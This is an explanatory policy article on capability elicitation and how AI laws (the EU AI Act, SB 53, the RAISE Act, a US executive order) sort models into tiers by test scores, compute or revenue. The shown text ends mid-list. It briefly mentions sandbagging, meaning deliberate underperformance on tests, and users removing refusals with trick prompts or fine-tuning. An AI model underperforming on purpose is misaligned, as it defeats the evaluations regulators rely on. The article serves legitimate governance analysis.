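# Capability elicitation as a legal basis for classifying AI models: testing, verification and reclassification

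## What is capability elicitation, and why would a law depend on it?

Capability elicitation means drawing out the best performance an AI model can reach on a task, through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. Some governments now regulate models more heavily if they can do dangerous or unusually powerful things, such as breaking into computer networks. Identifying those models requires testing, and the results depend a good deal on how hard the tester tries.

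A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It gains skills such as chemistry or programming through training, which adjusts the numbers using vast amounts of text and other data, rather than from developers writing those skills in by hand. Even the developer therefore learns what the finished model can do largely by trying it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

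A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among large AI developers, describes both exam questions graded by computer and trials in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to see which tasks they can automate. A company choosing an office assistant wants to know how the model performs on an ordinary day, whereas a regulator worried about hacking wants to know what a determined person could get out of it. A test built for the company's purpose will usually be a poor guide for the regulator.

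### Why a score belongs to a set-up

Suppose a law places a model in its upper tier once the model solves 50 of 100 hacking exercises. The developer of a model called Larch pastes in each exercise as plain text, asks once for a solution, and counts 30 correct. A second tester leaves Larch's parameters unchanged but gives it a command line where it can run its own code and ten tries at each exercise, and it solves 62.

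Part of the rise comes from allowing repeated attempts. If a model solves an exercise one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Whether that should count as ability depends on the task. An attacker can see immediately which attempt broke into the machine, so the nine failures matter little, but someone relying on a model for a delicate laboratory step may have no easy way to tell the right answer from the nine wrong ones. The command line also helps because Larch can run a draft, read the error message and fix the fault, whereas with the plain prompt it had to get everything right the first time.

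A score measures a model together with its prompt, tools, computing budget and any further training. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits these details is only a claim about "a testing configuration". Researchers often omit them. In their audit of published papers that test language models, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The computing budget is just as easy to overlook, yet the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget on hacking tasks raised the success rate by about the same amount.

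The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what it could do with better elicitation. Larch's first test left a gap of at least 32 exercises. The gap may be larger, because the second tester may also have missed something. Testers can measure such a gap only by eliciting more of what the model can do. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, people have in numerous cases drawn out a model's hidden abilities, sometimes long after its release.

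"Best performance" needs a limit, because a tester with enough money and data could train many models to hack, which would teach them the skill rather than reveal that they had it. The EU's Code of Practice for GPAI models sets the limit at what is realistic. The Code is a voluntary rulebook that providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a model and place it on the market, can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (2025) defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically, so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Signatories also commit to at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model. Larch's developer did not meet that standard, since any serious attacker would have a command line and be willing to try ten times.

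### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can do when a competent person sets it up and directs it, while a propensity is something it tends to do. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

Suppose the developer has also trained Larch to refuse hacking requests, and a careless tester gets only refusals and records a score of zero. That zero reflects Larch's propensity to refuse. A user who gets around the refusals with a trick prompt, or removes them by further training, can still use the capability that scored 62. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to check whether a low score comes from refusals, and to keep test-only versions with fewer safety restrictions. Capability and propensity are sometimes hard to separate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound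 risk?* acknowledges having no precise way to separate skills from propensities. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is an awkward case because a propensity lowers the score while the capability stays the same.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to base a tier on capability alone. Capability is the part of the risk that someone can test in advance, on the model itself. The rest depends on who wants to do harm, what else they would need, how well their targets defend themselves and how many people have the model. A developer knows little about most of that, and it can all change after the test. Propensity can also be tested, but it offers little reassurance about misuse if users can alter it. It matters much more when the concern is that a model might act harmfully of its own accord. Providers who set risk tiers under the Code define them by model capabilities, and may add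 propensities or estimates of risk. The underlying reason, given in *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, is that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and its reach.

Some specialists would prefer to tier models by risk itself. Drawing on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* for tiers based on expected harm, with numerical estimates of likelihood and severity like those used in nuclear power and aviation. For example, they suggest society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance. Where nobody can produce such numbers, they would use harm scenarios, and they would use capability only where scenarios fail as well. They object that a capability score leaves out the users and surroundings that turn an ability into a threat. That seems right, but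 they still expect capability tests to remain the baseline, because the tests are simpler to run and avoid much of the uncertainty in estimating likelihoods. Tiers based on expected harm would also still require elicitation, because an estimate of the harm Larch could do would rest on the wrong measure of its capability if it started from 30 exercises.

### From the test to the duty

A risk tier is a class of models to which a law or a company's policy attaches particular duties. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a model enters a higher tier. A model's test result is compared with the threshold to determine its tier, and the tier determines which duties apply. Larch can go through this process in two ways.

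| Link in the chain | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Plain prompt, one attempt | Command line, ten attempts |
| Test score | 30 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Threshold of 50 | Below | Above |
| Risk tier | Lower | Upper |
| Legal duties | Basic documentation | Further evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security |

The result can be wrong even if every later step is done correctly. In the first column, the graders mark 30 solutions accurately, an official correctly observes that 30 is less than 50, and the developer's lawyers apply the right chapter of the law. None of them learns anything new about Larch, so none of them can correct the mistake in the first step.

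A model that a weak test has wrongly placed in the lower tier also tends to stay there, because the duties most likely to expose the error apply only to the upper tier. The upper-tier duties in the table resemble those that the AI Act attaches to systemic-risk models, the upper tier of GPAI models. Providers who follow the Code keep monitoring these models after release, give independent external evaluators access to them, and revise their reports when better test methods cast doubt on the old results. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* offers partial protection because it also uses a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which does not depend on anyone's skill at testing.

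Poor elicitation is one of several ways a capability evaluation can go wrong. The Redwood Research post breaks an evaluation into four steps: specify the harm to measure, build a proxy task that resembles it, elicit the model's performance on that task, and extrapolate back to the harm. Larch's 100 exercises are a proxy for attacks on real networks, and may be a poor one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name adequate elicitation as a core assumption of AI evaluations, along with valid proxy tasks and thorough coverage of possible threats. They argue that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions well, and that regulation should require developers to state and defend each one.

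Elicitation is also a young practice. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation in general are only beginning to emerge. There has been some progress, as NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, places elicitation experiments in the design of the test protocol, before anyone writes or runs the evaluation code.

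### The two kinds of error

A false negative is a test result that misses a capability the model has, as Larch's 30 did. That result correctly showed that Larch could solve at least 30 exercises. Caputo and colleagues list this as a drawback of capability tests, which give only lower bounds. A regulator wants the upper bound. The Redwood Research post defines elicitation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on what a model might achieve once in use. To do this, the tester tries so hard that a real attacker is unlikely to do better.

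A false positive occurs when a test attributes to a model a capability that it lacks or that no realistic user could bring out. The exercises and their solutions may have leaked into the training data, so that the model repeats memorized answers when it seems to be reasoning. Or the tester may have trained the model on the task so heavily that it learned the skill during the test.

After a false negative, Larch goes on sale without the safeguards or security that its real abilities require, and the first person to discover the 62 may be a criminal. If the developer has published the weights, no later decision can recall the copies. After a false positive, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and paperwork, the release may be delayed, and users lose some of the model's usefulness. Caputo and colleagues take these losses seriously because mitigations are often costly and restrict legitimate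 use.

Developers, the Frontier Model Forum notes, may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That is an easy comparison, with nothing but more testing on the other side. A legal tier with expensive duties calls for a harder one. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, given everything the tests have shown. Placing it in the lower tier then has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative, and placing it in the upper tier has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. The upper tier is the better choice whenever

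*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false negative + cost of a false positive).

If a false negative is twenty times as bad as a false positive, the probability threshold for the upper tier is 1/21, just under 5%. A regulator could then sensibly put Larch in the upper tier while believing that it probably lacks the capability. The ratio of twenty is invented, and a real one would be hard to agree on, but any large ratio puts the threshold well below 50%.

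Developers are also more likely to challenge a classification that is too high than to report one that is too low. They have the motive, access and lawyers to contest a tier that is too high. They are also best placed to notice when a tier is too low, but have the least to gain from reporting it.

A safety margin can compensate for under-elicitation if it is large enough. Signatories to the Code include a margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and under-elicitation is one of the uncertainties it has to cover. If the invented law required upper-tier treatment from 40 exercises, ten below the real threshold, Larch's 30 would still be too low. A margin of 20 would have put Larch in the upper tier, but nobody could know that 20 was needed without first running the better test.

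### Who tests, who checks and who changes the tier

Classifying Larch involves testing it, judging whether the test was good enough to rely on, and using legal authority to place it in a tier or move it to another. One body could do all three jobs, though they have different requirements.

Running the test takes access, computing power and expertise. The developer has the most of all three, but also has a commercial interest in the result. A checker has to question the first result and try methods the first tester didn't, because repeating the plain prompt will give about 30 again and confirm a wrong result. Changing the tier takes legal power and a judgment about how much danger the public should bear. Caputo and colleagues would leave that judgment to governments and public deliberation. An outside expert who raises Larch's score to 62 has evidence for changing its tier but no legal power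 to change it. In the EU, the European Commission has that power. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Article 51 separates moving a model into an existing tier from redrawing the tiers. One paragraph lets the Commission decide that a particular model belongs among the systemic-risk models. Another requires it to amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, as the technology develops, which changes the criteria for every provider at once. Neither paragraph creates a third tier with its own duties, so that would take new legislation. Companies have more freedom with the tiers in their own safety policies. Providers that use such tiers under the Code must define at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they have to write new ones as their models reach the existing ones.

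Larch's score of 62 requires only the first kind of decision, because the upper tier already exists and the evidence concerns one model. If the second tester had found that Larch could shut down a well-defended power grid unaided, the upper tier's duties might be too light. Lawmakers would then have to consider a new tier, whose duties would apply to other developers as well.

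## Which laws already sort AI models into tiers, and by what measure?

The EU's AI Act defines its upper tier of general-purpose models by capability, but models usually fall into that tier because of the amount of computation used to train them. California, New York and South Korea also use training computation as a measure, and the two American states add a test of the developer's revenue. None of these laws uses a fixed score on a capability test to assign a model to a tier.

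The AI Act comes closest. It regulates AI systems (finished products, such as a tool for screening job applicants) by the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in marked-up text that the regulation did not change how GPAI models are classified.

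### Two routes into the EU's upper tier

Under Article 51(1), a GPAI model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It also qualifies if the European Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

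On a literal reading, classification by the capability route depends on elicitation, but Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark, a pass mark or who does the evaluating. Article 51(2) fills this gap with a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The presumption holds until someone rebuts it, so a model can enter the upper tier before anyone has tested it.

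A provider can work out roughly where it stands. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For language models the usual multiplier is about six. Suppose that Larch, the model from the hacking example, has 100 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Its training compute is then about

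6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and into the upper tier, though nobody would expect those tokens to make it noticeably more dangerous.

Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, a model's compute total includes the main training run and every other activity meant to improve its capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples) and generating synthetic data. If Larch's developer had used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate practice problems for Larch with another model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

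Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty can arise before the model is finished. If the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks and that the provider has not reported, it may designate the model itself.

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, regardless of how the model acquired them. A developer whose 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model matched the best on the market would therefore seem to have to notify, even though the model is below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a narrower duty that arises when a model meets the threshold, and it calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition". In practice, a provider that stays below the threshold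 has little reason to look for capabilities that would require it to notify.

### Arguing a model out of the tier

Article 52(2) lets a provider whose model has crossed the threshold contest the classification by presenting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In particular, the European Commission accepts arguments that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. If the Commission agrees, the upper-tier duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while it waits risks breaching them.

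Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider cannot rebut its model's systemic-risk classification just by showing that suitable measures mitigate the risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission keeps broad discretion over whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

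A provider that rebuts on capability relies on a low score, so this is the one point in the procedure where it gains directly from a weak test. Had Larch crossed the threshold, its developer could have offered the score of 30 out of 100 exercises as proof that the model was unremarkable. An official who accepted that score without checking the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts would have exempted a model that can solve 62. The provider bears the burden of proof, so the Commission can reject the argument solely because the elicitation was too weak to support it. Below the threshold, the burden falls on whoever claims that the model is more capable than it looks.

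### What the Commission weighs, and what follows

When the Commission uses the second route, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, Annex XIII tells it to take seven things into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
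- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the internal market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the fifth criterion in Annex XIII measures what the model can do. It mentions tools, so a score that Larch obtained with a command line would count. The first three criteria describe how much went into the model, and the last two describe how many people use it. The annex attaches no weights to the criteria, and because Article 51(1) refers to capabilities "or an impact", a model of moderate ability could in principle qualify because many people use it.

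Article 55 gives the provider of an upper-tier model four duties beyond the documentation and copyright rules that bind every GPAI provider. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers), and protect both the model and its hardware against cyberattack. In the upper tier, a provider that publishes its model's weights under an open-source licence also loses the exemptions it would have in the lower tier.

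Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their market access and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to the European Parliament, however, by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any standards for GPAI models. The Commission instead points providers to the voluntary Code of Practice, so how hard they must try to draw out a capability depends, for now, on that code.

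### A bar that moves with the best models

Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models, going by the abilities "recorded" in those models. The Act sets no absolute level of dangerous ability.

Suppose the best models on the market solve 60 of the 100 hacking exercises and the second tester gets Larch to solve 62, so Larch qualifies. A year later the best models solve 90. Larch can still solve 62 and break into the same machines, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem", because older models can lose the classification while their risks and uses stay the same. They also point out that if progress stalls and many models perform similarly, it becomes unclear which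 count as the most advanced.

A relative bar has some merit. An attacker who can get a model that scores 90 has little use for one that scores 62, and defenders who have the stronger model can repair many of the flaws that Larch would find. But if the newer models run only on their developers' servers behind strict safeguards, while anyone can download Larch, attackers may go on using Larch for years.

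The threshold also depends on how well people have tested the leading models, because a capability counts as "recorded" only if someone has elicited it and written it down. If the leading models' developers report results from ten attempts with a command line, while Larch's developer reports one attempt with a plain prompt, Larch will seem much further behind than it is. A fair comparison needs the same set-up for every model. Unreleased models apparently don't raise the threshold, since the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

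The compute presumption stays at 10²⁵ FLOP unless the Commission changes it. Under that threshold, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 will still be presumed to belong in the tier in 2030, even if it has fallen too far behind newer models to meet the definition.

### Is capability enough, or must there also be a risk?

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are sufficient for the upper tier. Hacker and colleagues argue that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. They concede that Article 51(1) seems to make capability enough, because it classifies a model that meets "any" of its conditions. But they worry that every leading model would then qualify, even one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented systemic harm. They therefore read Article 51 together with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. On that reading, the model must also pose a risk that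 is significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products other companies build on it.

The opposite reading fits the text better. According to Recital 111, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Article 52(2) already lets the provider of a harmless leading model argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition. That paragraph would have little purpose if the absence of risk kept a model out of the tier from the start. The example of near-perfect guardrails also conflicts with the Commission's position that mitigation does not rebut the presumption. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

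Whether capability alone is enough mostly affects who has to prove what. If it is, a high hacking score puts Larch in the tier, and its developer must argue that it doesn't belong there. If risk is a separate condition, whoever wants Larch in the tier must also show how its hacking ability could cause harm across the EU, which is much harder than running a test.

The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities can be read in three ways. If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly any risk qualifies, because older models pose it too. If it refers to the level of risk, a risk qualifies when the most advanced models make harm significantly more likely or more severe than lesser models do. The third and loosest reading requires only that the leading models have the relevant capability, even if many other models share it, as they do the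 ability to write text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading as policy but conclude that the second prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

That conclusion makes testing harder, because to show that Larch raises the level of risk, a tester must also test weaker models and elicit their capabilities just as thoroughly. Careless elicitation hides the increase if it happens with Larch and exaggerates it if it happens with the weaker models.

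Hacker and colleagues would prefer to decide separately which risks are systemic and which providers should have the Article 55 duties, two questions that the Act combines. Legislators could then limit the duties by compute, benchmark score, release date or company size for openly practical reasons, such as sparing small firms, without implying that only the most advanced models can do widespread damage. This would be tidier and would make clear that a compute threshold is a decision about whom to regulate.

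### Compute and revenue outside the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

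New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same pair of figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Its duties to manage safety risks apply only to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations.

A revenue test sorts companies roughly by whether they can afford to comply. That spares start-ups, but it also means lighter duties for a small firm with a dangerous model. Neither revenue nor training compute changes when someone finds a better way to test a model. An outside expert who raised Larch's score from 30 to 62 would have learned something important about Larch but would have given California, New York and South Korea no grounds for moving it to a higher tier.

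The US executive order of June 2026 uses a capability test for "covered frontier models", but developers take part voluntarily. Binding federal tiers exist only as proposals. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). They would have to publish risk frameworks, disclose their models' capabilities, report safety incidents and have an independent party verify their compliance. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A House Democratic commission on AI declined to support the draft, while the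 Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted it to override more state law.

In July the draft's sponsors turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill's duties would vary with the developer's size. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists model cards (published descriptions of a model and its test results), independent audits and incident reports among them. An auditor might well notice poor elicitation, but the tier would still depend on the developer's size.

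| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider notifies; Commission rules on any rebuttal | Article 55 duties |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | Commission | Article 55 duties |
| California, SB 53 (in effect from January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer applies the test; state attorney general enforces | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers |
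| New York, RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developer applies the test; state enforces | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in effect from January 2026) | Compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Operator applies the test; science ministry supervises | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life |
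| *Proposal:* Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Frontier developer, mainly above $500 million revenue | Developer, subject to independent verification | Risk framework, disclosure, incident reports |
| *Proposal:* FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Size of frontier developer | Developer, subject to independent audit | Model cards, risk framework, audits, incident reports |

### Is training compute a good measure?

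Legislators like to measure models by training compute because the figure is available early. A developer has to book chips before it trains a model, so it knows months ahead whether it will cross a threshold and can prepare its safeguards and paperwork. It can't get a capability score until it has something to test.

Compute is also simple to check. The European Commission values it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A regulator can estimate the same number from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The Act requires providers to document training compute, training time and energy use, so a provider that falsified these figures would have to make them agree with one another. A model that underperforms on purpose also cannot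 reduce the amount of compute used to train it.

The Commission itself calls the link between compute and capability imperfect. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (an assumed rate), an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would take about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones the threshold was meant to catch while staying well below it.

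The cost of running a finished model also affects its attainable score, because it limits how many attempts anyone can make. If that cost fell tenfold after Larch's release, an attacker who could originally afford ten attempts at each exercise could afford a hundred. Larch's attainable score would probably rise, although its training compute had not changed.

The EU's upper tier covers only general-purpose models, so lowering its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would not bring in a model that can only design proteins, even though such a model might be dangerous with far less compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude from this category a model that only transcribes speech or plays chess, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Hacker and colleagues add that a compute threshold can miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that few institutions depend on.

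Capabilities can also grow after training. Better tools can improve a model without adding any training compute, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can teach it a narrow skill. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larch that would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could use a thousandth of that compute to make Larch much better at hacking and take on none of a provider's duties.

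Almost everyone involved seems to agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date, though they draw different conclusions. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025), and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which it adopts without reopening the whole law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the systemic-risk criteria among the matters it had postponed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had still not committed to an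 update. The amended Act of July 2026 kept the figure.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the tier's purpose. If the tier is meant to cover the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) says, the threshold should rise, because 10²⁵ FLOP no longer distinguishes them from other models. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it if the tier is meant to cover models that can do serious damage, since training such a model now takes less compute. A higher threshold would exempt many ordinary models from duties they may not need, but would also leave more models like Larch in the lower tier unless someone tests them properly.

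## How does the United States government test for "covered frontier models"?

US federal officials decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by testing how well it can hack. The test and the score a model has to reach are both classified. Developers submit models voluntarily. As of early December 2026, no model is publicly known to have received the label.

The scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the president already has the legal power to bind them.

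### What the order sets up

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. The Treasury shares the work with the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Section 3 of the order lays out these steps:

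1. The agencies build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and keep it up to date.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the CISA director and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.
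3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

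In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe them as the last month before public release. The length was something of a compromise. Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch* reported that one draft had a 90-day window, while several companies were pushing for about 14 days.

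The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. It assigns the director "such a determination", but the only determination in the preceding sentence is where to set the threshold. On a strict reading, the order doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model crosses it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the director as also having the final decision on each model. That is probably the intention, since a developer who asks about its model needs an answer from someone.

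The "covered frontier model" label does not itself impose any duties, unlike the EU's systemic-risk tier. The order treats covered models partly as defensive tools, and directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

The order also doesn't specify what tools the model gets during the test, how many attempts it may make, how much computing power it can use, or whether the testers use a version with its refusals removed. Depending on these choices, Larch could score 30 or 62 on the same classified exercises. The agencies may have settled all of this in the classified process, and the NSA has many skilled hackers, so its elicitation may be excellent, but outsiders can't tell. The order provides no appeal, and under Section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

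### The testing agreements that came before

The government was already testing frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before deployment since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its hacking ability.

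The CAISI agreements are broader than the order because they cover effects on national security and public safety generally and allow testing after release as well as before it. Gold reported for CNN that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that CAISI had renegotiated its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic and would test versions of models with their guardrails removed, which prevents refusals from lowering the scores.

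CAISI's evaluations didn't place models in tiers. The order introduced a tier and put the NSA in charge of it. The NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST about the threshold, and NIST's director has only a consulting role in building the scheme as a whole. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the agencies carry out the order.

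### What happened after June

The government restricted the models of two companies before the new benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by a non-profit that is suing the government. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

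Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners whom the administration had approved, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said Sol had not crossed the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety policy. Public information does not establish whether officials were applying a lower threshold than OpenAI's or acting on something other than a threshold.

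On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers expected to be able to read the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official's reply that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that saw it are largely working from memory.

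What is known of the contents comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026) published on 4 August, that:

- a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either;
- the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download;
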